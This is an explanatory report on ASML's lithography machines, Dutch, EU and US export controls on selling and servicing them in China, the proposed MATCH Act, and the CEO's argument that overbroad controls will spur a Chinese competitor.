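# ASML's warning that US export controls push China to build its own chipmaking machines

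## Lithography machines and the rules on selling them to China

ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. In the autumn of 2026 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warned that export controls led by the United States could defeat their own purpose. He told the Financial Times that a country with no hope of buying foreign machines will develop its own faster and may in time become a strong competitor. The Russian state agency Sputnik relayed the remarks in *阿斯麦公司总裁：对技术出口施加过度限制将使中国更加强大* (2026). The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because the processors that train and run large AI models depend on ASML's most advanced machines, and the controls are largely meant to limit how many such chips China can make.

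Fouquet accepts that some technology should be kept from China. He disagrees with Washington about which less advanced machines the controls should also cover, and that depends on what each kind of machine can print.

### How a lithography machine works

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds each layer by the same sequence of steps, which ASML sets out in its annual report for 2025:

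1. A machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer.
2. Another coats the film with photoresist, a substance that reacts to light.
3. The lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the resist.
4. Baking and developing fix the pattern in the resist.
5. Reactive gases etch away the excess material and leave the circuit pattern behind.
6. For some layers, a beam of ions tunes the electrical properties of the silicon.
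7. The fab strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer.

Turning a blank wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

ASML's *Lithography principles* explains that the third step works much like a slide projector in reverse. Light passes through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, and the optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. The machine prints one copy, moves the wafer slightly and prints the next, until copies fill the wafer. Two measures of quality matter for the export rules. Resolution is the size of the finest detail the machine can print. Overlay is how accurately it places a new pattern on top of an existing one.

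The machines need constant correction to stay that accurate. The light pulses heat the optics by thousandths of a degree and distort the image by nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), enough to spoil chips, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. Thousands of small actuators shift the lenses or mirrors to compensate. A fab that buys such a machine therefore also buys years of servicing, including spare parts, repairs, calibration and software updates. Servicing can also improve machines already in use, since ASML sells upgrade packages that make them faster and better at aligning a chip's layers. About 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold in the past thirty years are still in use. A control on new sales doesn't restrict the servicing or upgrading of existing machines unless the rule-makers address servicing separately.

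### What separates EUV, immersion and dry machines

One formula, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the resolution of any of these machines. For a pattern of evenly spaced lines it reads:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, or roughly the width of a line. The numerical aperture describes how much light the optics can collect, and k1 is a coefficient for everything else in the process, such as the illumination, the resist and the design of the mask. Engineers can lower k1 only to 0.25, which ASML's *Rayleigh criterion equation* gives as the physical limit. The limit exists because a fine pattern on the mask diffracts light into several beams, and the optics must collect at least two of them to form an image of the lines. When those two beams enter at opposite edges of the lens, the distance from one line to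 the next is half the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture. The half-pitch is half that distance, or a quarter of the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, which makes k1 0.25.

A manufacturer can print finer lines by shortening the wavelength or raising the numerical aperture. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 248 or 193 nm. Dry DUV machines have air between the lens and the wafer, which keeps the numerical aperture below 1. ASML exceeded that limit in 2003 with immersion lithography, which uses a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to raise the numerical aperture to 1.35 without changing the wavelength.

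Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines instead use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, one-fourteenth as long. Most materials absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than a hundred layers of material and is polished to less than the thickness of an atom. The numerical aperture is only 0.33, or 0.55 in the newest model, but the shorter wavelength more than makes up for it.

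At the limit of k1 = 0.25, an immersion machine has a resolution of 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. A standard EUV machine has a resolution of 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 10 nm.

| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest half-pitch in one exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 248 nm | below 1 | above 62 nm |
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | below 1 | above 48 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | about 36 nm |
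| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | about 10 nm |
| EUV, newest model | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | about 6 nm |

These are lower limits, and features in real production are somewhat coarser. A fab with EUV machines reserves them for the most intricate layers and uses other machines for the rest. DUV machines still print most of the layers in the industry's chips.

### How immersion machines print finer lines than one exposure allows

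The 36 nm limit applies to a single exposure. Before EUV was ready, chipmakers got below it by printing one layer in several passes, a technique called multiple patterning. In the simplest version, a fab prints every other line of a dense pattern and etches those lines into a hard film. It then coats the wafer again, shifts the image by half the spacing, and prints the missing lines in the gaps. Each exposure stays within the limit, but the finished pattern is twice as dense, with an ideal half-pitch of about 18 nm.

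A variant called self-aligned patterning uses chemistry to double the density of lines. The fab prints a set of lines, deposits a thin film on the sides of each one and then removes the original lines, leaving two narrow walls in place of each line. Repeating the process doubles the density again, to 9 nm in the ideal case. The fab still needs further exposures to cut the stripes into a useful circuit.

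On paper, an immersion machine can match a standard EUV machine, and to some extent it has done so in practice. The generation names that chipmakers use, such as "7 nm", do not measure anything on the chip. TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest contract chipmaker, ran its first 7 nm process without EUV. The finest wiring in that process had a pitch of about 40 nm, or a half-pitch of 20 nm, which immersion machines can reach with double patterning. This is why the argument over China has moved from EUV to the older immersion machines.

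Printing a layer in several passes adds steps and lowers yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Each extra pass requires more coating, exposing, etching and inspection, usually another mask, and machine time that could have been used to print something else. ASML lists fewer masks, fewer process steps and better yield among the advantages of a single EUV exposure. It has an interest in selling EUV machines, but simple arithmetic supports the claim about yield. If, for illustration, each pass leaves 99 percent of the chips unharmed and a design has ten critical layers, about 90 percent of the chips survive with one pass per layer and about 67 percent with four.

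Overlay errors, which shift one set of lines relative to the other, make matters worse. In a pattern with 18 nm gaps, an error of 2.4 nm widens one gap by 13 percent and narrows its neighbour by as much. An error of 1.5 nm changes them by 8 percent. So if two machines have the same resolution, the one with better overlay is much better for multiple patterning. The Dutch rules use 1.50 and 2.40 nm as overlay thresholds.

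### The companies

ASML sold 327 lithography systems in 2025 and had sales of €32.7 billion. It is the only maker of EUV machines. In DUV, its main competitors are the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Of the two, only Nikon makes immersion machines. Customers in China accounted for 36.1 percent of ASML's sales in 2024 and 29.1 percent in 2025, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026, as Zhang reported in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

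Three Chinese companies come up repeatedly in the dispute. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), in Shanghai, is China's largest contract chipmaker and uses immersion machines for its most advanced production. Huawei, best known for phones and telecoms equipment, designs China's leading AI chips and relies on SMIC to make them. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) builds lithography machines and is China's closest equivalent to ASML, though it is far behind.

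### The controls from 2019 to 2024

The oldest restriction covers EUV machines. They need a Dutch export licence to leave the Netherlands, and the Dutch government has withheld that licence for China since 2019. Reuters, in a report carried by the broker XM as *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, wrote that the Dutch government, under US pressure, had never allowed ASML to ship these machines to Chinese customers. Fortune, in *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024), instead attributed the restriction to US rules imposed in 2019.

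On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department went beyond targeting one machine and began requiring a licence for US equipment bound for any Chinese fab that made advanced chips. For processors, that meant roughly the 14 nm generation and newer. The rules also barred "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and US companies) from supporting such fabs without a licence, even when the equipment was foreign. ASML told its US staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it worked out what the rule covered. Its annual report for 2025 still lists limits on support by US persons for foreign-made items that go to advanced fabs in China.

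There are two ways US export rules can apply to a Dutch machine shipped from a Dutch factory. The first is if US-made components exceed a set share of the machine's value, normally 25 percent for a destination such as China. The second is the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology or software, or in a plant whose key equipment derives from them, even if the goods contain no US components. The US used this rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC, whose fabs in Taiwan rely on US tools, and again in October 2022 to control advanced AI chips. Both rules could affect ASML because its subsidiary Cymer develops and builds light sources in San Diego.

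For lithography, however, the US at first chose persuasion. In January 2023 it reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan, but few details came out at the time. ASML was not represented at the talks, which Peter Wennink, Fouquet's predecessor, called "geopolitical, not geobusiness" (Meyer, *Pivotal chipmaking player ASML is about to help the U.S. stymie Chinese*, 2023). Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023 and covered 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including advanced immersion machines like Nikon's. The Dutch controls followed on 1 September, on grounds of national security (Dutch government, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023).

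The Dutch order, published in the official gazette (Staatscourant, 2023), defines the machines by what they can do and never mentions ASML's model names. It covers any lithography machine that uses light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which includes EUV machines. It also covers machines that use wavelengths of 193 nm or longer if they have both a smallest feature of 45 nm or less and an overlay of 1.50 nm or less.

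The 45 nm condition uses the formula given above, and which machines meet it depends on the value of k1. The older international control list, which about forty states maintain under the Wassenaar Arrangement, set k1 at 0.35. At that value an immersion machine has a calculated resolution of 50 nm and is not covered. The Dutch rules set k1 at 0.25, which lowers the figure to 36 nm and brings the machine under the limit. A dry machine cannot get below 48 nm even at that value, so the resolution test covers immersion machines but not dry ones. The overlay test then limits the licence requirement to newer immersion machines, which in ASML's catalogue meant the NXT:2000i and later models.

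ASML could still ship some of the newer models under licence until the end of 2023, but the Dutch government cut that period short by partly revoking a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. ASML disclosed the revocation, which affected a small number of Chinese customers, on 1 January 2024 in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

By then the US had gone further on its own. Its rules of 17 October 2023 restricted sales of two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to a limited number of advanced fabs. The US claimed authority over the machines because they contained some US components, and for this purpose it lowered the permitted share of US content to zero. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what was left of Dutch sovereignty, and ASML had to apply to both governments under separate rules.

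The Netherlands adopted the restriction itself. From 7 September 2024, exporting machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm required a Dutch licence, according to the order in the Staatscourant (2024). The US rule had an exception for countries that list the same equipment in their own controls, so the Dutch government, not the US, now decided on exports of the 1970i and 1980i. ASML, in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances. The Dutch rule was broader than the American one in that it covered every export of these models outside the EU, while the US had targeted advanced fabs. The Dutch government, in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), stressed that it would judge applications case by case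 and was not imposing a ban. But as Wccftech pointed out in *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines*, the 1980i was at the bottom of ASML's immersion range, so the whole range now needed a licence. ASML's product brief recommended the 1980i for multiple patterning.

In April 2024, Fortune reported that the Biden administration was also urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese customers had bought before the controls began. The Netherlands has not ordered a general stop, but its September 2024 order also covers software specially designed for the "use" of the listed machines, which EU export law defines to include maintenance and repair. A software update for a Chinese customer's 1980i can therefore need its own licence, even if the machine was installed years ago.

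The last large US package came on 2 December 2024. The Commerce Department added 140 companies, most of them Chinese, to its Entity List, a register of firms that cannot receive goods under US export control without a licence. It also wrote a new foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment, so that tools made with US technology in countries such as Malaysia or Singapore would need US permission to go to China. The Netherlands, Japan and some thirty other countries were exempt. This exemption explains much of the later politics, because the rule could have covered ASML's machines, and Washington had agreed not to apply it to the Dutch on the understanding that they would run comparable controls themselves.

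### Changes since 2025

The rules on lithography machines have changed little since then. On 1 April 2025 the Netherlands extended its export controls to certain measuring and inspection equipment. The Dutch government described the additions as a very limited number of goods and technologies in *Klever export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to be tightened* (2025). That autumn the US extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended the change until 10 November 2026 as part of a trade agreement with China. ASML expected the rule to affect only a few of its business partners.

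In November 2025 the EU added some of the Dutch controls, including those on immersion machines, to its common list, so all member states now require a licence to export this equipment from the EU. The *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), published in the Staatscourant, keeps the Dutch national list for equipment that the EU list leaves out. Nothing changed in practice for ASML, because it already needed Dutch permission.

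### What ASML may sell and service in China in late 2026

| Machine | Sale to China | Servicing in China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | Not possible: the Dutch government withholds the licence | Does not arise, since ASML has sold none there |
| Immersion, NXT:2000i and newer | Only with a Dutch licence, and ASML told Chinese customers not to expect these models from 2024 | Legal for machines already there, within the limits below |
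| Immersion, NXT:1970i and 1980i | With a Dutch licence, case by case | Legal, within the limits below |
| Dry DUV | The Dutch lithography controls require no licence | Legal, within the US limits below |

US persons may not support advanced Chinese fabs without a US licence, so ASML has to use other staff to service machines there. Servicing the immersion machines on the control lists can also require an export licence for software. Further US restrictions on particular Chinese companies apply to both sales and servicing wherever goods of US origin are involved.

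Within those limits, ASML's engineers still service the machines it has sold. A complete stop to servicing was only under discussion as of 24 November 2026, according to *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. The pseudonymous blogger @lithos_graphein, in *Lithography War* (2026), cites an estimate that ASML would have to stop servicing 350 advanced lithography machines in operation. The Senate's version of the MATCH Act, a US bill, would impose such a stop and also ban the sale of every immersion machine to China. At the end of November, Congress was still considering adding it to the annual defence bill, the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026).

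## The MATCH Act, the bill ASML is arguing against

MATCH stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. Since December 2024 the US has exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its broadest rule on chipmaking equipment, because both run controls of their own. The bill would give them a few months to bring those controls up to the American standard. If they failed, the US would apply its own controls to their companies.

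Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April with ten co-sponsors from both parties. His office presented it in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026) as a way to close gaps in existing controls. The bill has since gained co-sponsors, and AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republicans and 9 Democrats. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April with three co-sponsors, the Republican Jim Risch and the Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer, who leads his party in the Senate.

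Baumgartner then rewrote the House bill for its committee vote on 22 April, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). All three texts share a basic design but differ on servicing, the deadline and what happens if US officials do nothing.

### Which machines and which buyers

The bill would restrict some equipment everywhere in China, and almost all equipment at certain Chinese factories.

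The countrywide restriction covers machines and components that China cannot yet make in sufficient volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* calls these "chokepoint" technologies. Under the Senate bill, Chinese production is sufficient if it could meet 75 percent of demand from China and the other "countries of concern", which include Russia, Iran and North Korea. Its quality is comparable if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be equally willing to use the Chinese tool.

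US officials would apply that test to most equipment, but the Senate bill and the original House bill already list all immersion lithography machines. The House bill adds "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", so the overlay thresholds in the Dutch rules would no longer matter. An old NXT:1980i, which the Dutch government now licenses case by case, would face the same restriction as ASML's newest immersion model. Because both bills list immersion machines, the restriction would stay in place even if a Chinese company began selling a good one, and ASML could be barred from a market where it had a local competitor.

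The House substitute refers to entries in the US list of controlled goods, and it widens the entry for lithography machines by dropping one of its conditions. It doesn't use the word "immersion", but The Next Web, reporting on the committee vote, expected the bill to cut China off from the immersion machines that ASML sells there.

The restriction is much broader at the factories of Chinese companies that make advanced chips and at sites belonging to particular firms. There it covers any "applicable item", which means nearly anything made with US technology, including spare parts, software and the dry DUV machines that need no Dutch licence today. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* lists five chip companies that the bill would restrict by statute: SMIC, Huawei, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The Commerce Department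 now decides which companies go on the Entity List and can take them off, but it could not remove a company that Congress had written into law.

The list of restricted buyers also includes Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. SMEE, for instance, would lose access to foreign parts that contain US technology. Under the House substitute, officials would have to consider controls on components such as DUV light sources, optics and lasers, which a company needs to build its own lithography machine. So the bill is aimed at China's self-sufficiency drive as well as its chip production.

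The substitute narrows the list of buyers. It no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, and it covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC only at sites that were already under US restrictions on 1 January 2026. It also drops a clause from the earlier texts that would have extended the restrictions to companies with joint ventures or research agreements with the named firms. It would still cover a Huawei fab that makes advanced chips, because it covers all Chinese-owned fabs that make them.

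Foreign companies' existing fabs in China, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, are exempt in all three texts.

### What happens when the deadline passes

If the president signed the Senate version on 31 December 2026, US diplomats would have to start talks with the allies at once. By 1 March 2027 officials would send Congress a list of the equipment and factories covered, and by 31 March they would brief it on the talks. The allies' 150 days would run out on 30 May. The administration could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days (28 August at the latest), if it certified that the ally was taking concrete steps to comply.

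To comply, the Netherlands would have to refuse licences for listed equipment going anywhere in China other than the exempt foreign-owned fabs, and for any applicable item going to a restricted factory. It could use different legal instruments from the American ones as long as they had the same practical effect.

The House and Senate texts differ on what happens if US officials do nothing. Under both House texts, US controls take effect unless officials certify that every allied supplier has complied. The Senate bill requires a separate finding for each country. Before imposing controls on Dutch exports, officials would have to certify that the Netherlands had not complied, that they had exhausted diplomatic channels, that those channels had failed and that further delay would materially undermine US security. If they certified nothing, they would miss a legal deadline, but the bill would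 not trigger any controls. The Senate text would therefore make it easier for an administration to avoid a dispute with the Dutch government.

If the US did step in, it would need a legal basis for controlling a Dutch machine shipped from a Dutch factory. The bill provides several:

- **US content.** The normal threshold of 25 percent falls to zero, so any controlled American part would be enough.
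- **US technology.** The foreign direct product rule would apply to machines made with American technology or software.
- **Chips inside the machine.** The bill covers foreign products containing chips that officials may presume someone designed or made with US technology. Most modern chips fit that description, and a lithography machine is full of them.
- **Conditions on components.** The US could restrict what ASML does with American parts. It could, for example, allow the export of light sources from ASML's subsidiary Cymer only for machines that will not go to China.

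The last of these may be the hardest for ASML to escape, because it would still need the light source even if the Dutch government rejected the American claim to control the finished machine.

The House substitute adds two options. Officials could remove the exemptions allied countries now have, or extend an existing US rule, General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to sell, finance or service goods they know are involved in an export violation. The Commerce Department would also have to write to the chief executives of the foreign equipment makers, presumably including Fouquet, to set out their obligations and the penalties.

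If the Netherlands later adopted matching controls, the US could lift its own. If Washington then concluded that the Dutch had weakened theirs, it would have to reimpose the US controls within 60 days.

### How the versions differ on servicing

All three texts define servicing broadly enough to include training, remote troubleshooting and passing on good maintenance practice. They differ on whether a company could get a licence to do any of it.

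| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 22 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences to sell listed equipment | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Licences to service machines at restricted factories | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Licence required, no clear standard |
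| US controls if officials certify nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

Under a policy of denial, officials refuse applications as a rule, while a presumption of denial leaves applicants some chance of making their case. The main clauses of the House substitute require a licence for servicing but set neither standard. However, a clause on reporting to Congress requires officials to certify that they review servicing licences "under the same standard", directly after a clause about the presumption of denial. A strict administration could read that as an instruction to refuse most applications, while a lenient one could point to the main clauses and approve them.

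Press reports have often confused the versions. After the April vote, for example, The Next Web described the bill as having a 150-day deadline and a servicing ban, which matches the original House bill and the Senate bill but not the substitute.

By December, negotiators had apparently combined the two approaches. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the version meant for the defence bill gave allies 150 days, as in the Senate text. Companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines but would not be banned outright, which is closer to the House substitute.

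### One machine before and after

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML stations full-time staff at fabs to carry out preventive maintenance, calibrate the tools and swap parts. If SMIC runs an NXT:1980i machine in a Shanghai fab that makes advanced chips, these staff may currently service it as long as they aren't US persons. Some software updates need a Dutch licence, and parts of US origin can need an American one.

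No version of the bill would force SMIC to switch the machine off or send it back. Limits on servicing would take effect only when the Netherlands adopted matching controls or the US imposed its own. From then on, ASML engineers would need a licence to recalibrate the machine in Shanghai or diagnose a fault remotely from Veldhoven.

Under the Senate bill, officials would refuse that licence. SMIC would have to rely on its own technicians and stored spare parts, and some experts cited by ChinaTalk think tools maintained this way would stop working within a year. Under the December compromise, ASML could apply for the licence, and whether the machine kept running would depend on how American officials handled the application.

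The outcome also depends on who owns the machine. The exemption for existing foreign-owned fabs should protect the same model at a Samsung plant. Read literally, the Senate bill would end ASML's support even at a Chinese fab that makes only older chips and has no links to the named companies, because its countrywide controls cover servicing and apply to every immersion machine.

### From introduction to the defence bill

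*US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that the House text, revised before the bill's first vote, dropped many of the original restrictions, including countrywide curbs on cryogenic etching tools made by the American company Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill along with more than twenty other export-control measures. Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China cannot make its own chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years.

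Neither chamber then held a separate vote on the bill. The Senate version was still in committee as of 22 July (TrendForce, 2026). By then, supporters had turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Coverage posted by Senator Banks's office (2026) on 15 July reported that the MATCH Act was in the manager's amendment to the Senate's defence bill, a package of changes assembled by the senators managing the bill. The package also included two bills on AI chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the most advanced chips to China for 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips sold abroad. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called the move a new escalation in the technology rivalry.

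Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill in July because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran. Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee. The final text therefore depended on negotiations between the two chambers. American Compass, a conservative think tank, published a letter urging House leaders to keep all three chip measures in it.

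The MATCH Act had been in the Senate Banking Committee since April. On 3 December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the measures to the defense bill and needed only Scott's approval.

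### Status on 9 December 2026

The agreement soon looked less secure. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, said that the MATCH Act was too broad and needed changes, and that it might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not make them in time. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported his remarks on 8 December, when the Dutch trade minister was about to arrive in Washington to lobby against the bill. Gallego still expected enough political support for further limits on China's access to chip technology. Allegations that Nvidia chips had been smuggled to China had intensified the debate.

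House Republicans published the defence bill's new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), that same day. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, in *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), reported on 9 December that the bill would cap shipments of certain chips to China at half the volume sold to customers in the US and bar export licences for the most advanced ones. Its short report did not mention chipmaking equipment, so it doesn't show whether negotiators kept or dropped the MATCH Act.

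If the final defence bill includes the MATCH Act, both chambers still have to pass the bill and the president has to sign it. He cannot veto only part of a bill, so he would have to veto the whole defence bill to stop the Act.

If the MATCH Act is left out of this year's defence bill and Congress doesn't pass it separately, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors could reintroduce the same text the next day, but it would get a new number and the April committee vote would no longer count. If it then passed as part of the next annual defence bill in December 2027, a 150-day deadline would not expire until May 2028.

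The Trump administration's position on the bill is unclear, and reports on the December negotiations do not attribute one to it. Its record suggests some reluctance, as it has been willing to give up other export controls for commercial or diplomatic reasons. In 2025 the White House backed Nvidia's successful effort to remove the Gain AI Act, an earlier measure on chip exports, from that year's defence bill. The administration also suspended its 2025 extension of the Entity List as part of its trade agreement with China. Neither decision concerned lithography machines.

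## ASML's case: sell China older machines so that it does not build its own

The MATCH Act would end ASML's sales of immersion machines to Chinese-owned fabs, including those that make only older chips. ASML mainly objects that a ban this broad would speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency and help create a Chinese competitor. Fouquet would rather keep the newest machines out of China and go on selling it older ones, a policy he calls a generation gap.

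### What ASML's executives said in 2026

Fouquet gave his warning in an interview with the Financial Times, which other outlets began relaying on 28 September. Some of them overstated it. The Russian state network RT ran its story under the headline *Las sanciones de EE.UU. solo harán a China más fuerte* (2026), or "US sanctions will only make China stronger". In the remark it quoted, Fouquet said only that exporting countries will get the opposite of what they want if they go too far. Amprazis (2026), in *ASML*, told Greek readers that "strict" sanctions have this effect, but Fouquet had spoken of excessive ones. Vesti, a Russian state news site, confused the two kinds of machine and said the dispute was about EUV.

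Some versions of the warning say China would produce an "uncontrollable" competitor. In Sputnik's account of the interview, Fouquet speaks only of a strong one, so "uncontrollable" is more likely a reporter's word than his. It is still a fair inference, because the Dutch government can withhold a licence for an ASML machine but cannot control where a Chinese company sells its own.

Fouquet was talking about export limits in general. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, applied the argument to the MATCH Act on 14 October, when he told reporters that passing the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to Zhang. Fouquet raised the subject again at a forum in November and in a 25 November interview with the news site Semafor. A Chinese summary of that interview, 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), has the most detail on the policy he would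 prefer.

### The argument step by step

Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Governments have legitimate reasons to keep some technology from China.
2. If they restrict too much, Chinese buyers lose hope of getting foreign machines.
3. Buyers without hope work much harder to develop machines of their own.
4. At some point that work produces a strong competitor.
5. So beyond a certain level, tighter controls defeat their own purpose.

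Unlike people who oppose export controls altogether, Fouquet isn't asking for permission to sell EUV machines to China, and he has been keen to show that ASML complies with the ban. When the American side raised suspicions that some of the machines had reached China, ASML supplied a list of every EUV machine it had delivered. The list showed 314 in operation and 26 retired, with none in mainland China.

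The second and third steps are claims about psychology. Fouquet explained them to Reuters in May 2026 by comparing a desert with a garden. People who expect no more food will start growing it, he said, because it is "a matter of survival" (Global Times relayed the remark). Ordinary economics would also give the same result. A new maker of lithography machines needs fabs that will run its early, unreliable models in production, report the faults and pay for the next version. Few fabs will do that while they can buy a better machine from ASML. If ASML has to leave, they have little choice, and the local maker gains customers, money and practical experience.

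Fouquet's evidence that ASML's sales have held China back is the company's market share, which he told Semafor had been close to 100 percent in China for almost thirty years. That can't be right for every kind of lithography machine, given the competition from Nikon and Canon, but it is more believable for immersion machines. A share near that level does show that Chinese fabs preferred ASML's machines while they could get them. It is weaker evidence that the sales kept China from building its own, because the machines are extremely hard to build and a Chinese company might have failed even if every fab in the country had been willing to buy from it.

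The fourth step fits poorly with Fouquet's other statements. In May 2026 he gave TechCrunch an interview, *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet on his company's monopoly* (2026), whose headline included "no one is coming for us". DIGITIMES Asia covered an earlier podcast appearance in *ASML CEO signals US advantage as China faces 10~15 year gap*. In 2024 he thought China would struggle to recreate EUV, according to Fortune (2024).

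These statements make the warning less alarming, though they are compatible with it if the gap is wide but closing. A supporter of the MATCH Act could agree with all of them and conclude that controls keep the exporting countries ahead for ten years or more. To show that controls backfire, Fouquet would have to say how much sooner a Chinese competitor would emerge because of them, but in the Financial Times interview he said only that one would emerge at some point.

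Even if a ban sped up China's work on its own machines, the exporting countries might not lose any of their advantage in chipmaking. Suppose, for illustration, that China would have a good immersion machine of its own in 2035 without a ban, and in 2030 with a ban starting in 2027. From 2027 to 2030, Chinese fabs could not buy any good immersion machines. From 2030 to 2035, they would use Chinese machines instead of ASML's. At no point in those eight years would they be better equipped than without the ban. They would benefit only if the Chinese maker went on to build better machines than ASML would have been allowed to sell, or used what it had learned to develop EUV machines sooner.

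That second possibility is realistic, since a company that has mastered precise stages, optics and overlay has learned part of what EUV requires. Until then, ASML loses sales, and the Dutch and US governments lose the ability to threaten a cutoff later, when it might matter more. Fouquet's case is therefore much stronger as an argument about keeping influence over China than about how many chips China can make in the next few years.

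### The generation gap

In the Semafor interview, Fouquet proposed an alternative in which ASML would keep selling China machines that are more than ten years behind the leading edge. He argued that this would keep China as far behind the most advanced chipmakers as it is now and leave room to do business. In his view, a country completely shut out of the global supply chain would only double its investment in its own technology.

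One reading of a ten-year lag is that the machines China can buy would improve as ASML's best machines improve. EUV machines entered volume production around 2019, so China could buy the first of them around 2029. Washington would not accept that, and Fouquet's support for the EUV ban suggests this is not what he means.

He presumably means a fixed line, with DUV on one side and EUV on the other, but such a line becomes less useful over time. Selling China older ASML machines discourages it from developing its own only while those machines are clearly better than anything Chinese companies can supply. Sterling reported on 28 July 2026, in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, that China had launched a home-grown type of advanced lithography machine. If Chinese machines catch up with the NXT:1980i, access to the 1980i will no longer discourage further development.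 ASML would then need permission to sell something newer to keep its customers, and the generation gap would shrink.

A machine's age is also a poor guide to what a fab can do with it. Using multiple patterning, a fab whose machines are ten years behind can make chips that are considerably less than ten years behind.

The bill targets the equipment that China can't yet make for itself, because that is where a ban hurts most. By Fouquet's reasoning, exporting countries should be most careful to keep selling those same machines, because China would otherwise learn to build them.

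### How the argument has changed since 2023

Fouquet's predecessor Wennink made the same prediction in January 2023, when the Dutch and US governments were negotiating the first controls on immersion machines. He told Bloomberg that if China could not buy the machines, it would eventually develop them itself. On an earnings call that month, he described an industry "bifurcating into blocs", which Fortune (2023) linked to both export controls and national efforts to develop local chipmaking. After retiring, he complained that governments were conducting the discussion "on the basis of ideology" instead of facts and numbers.

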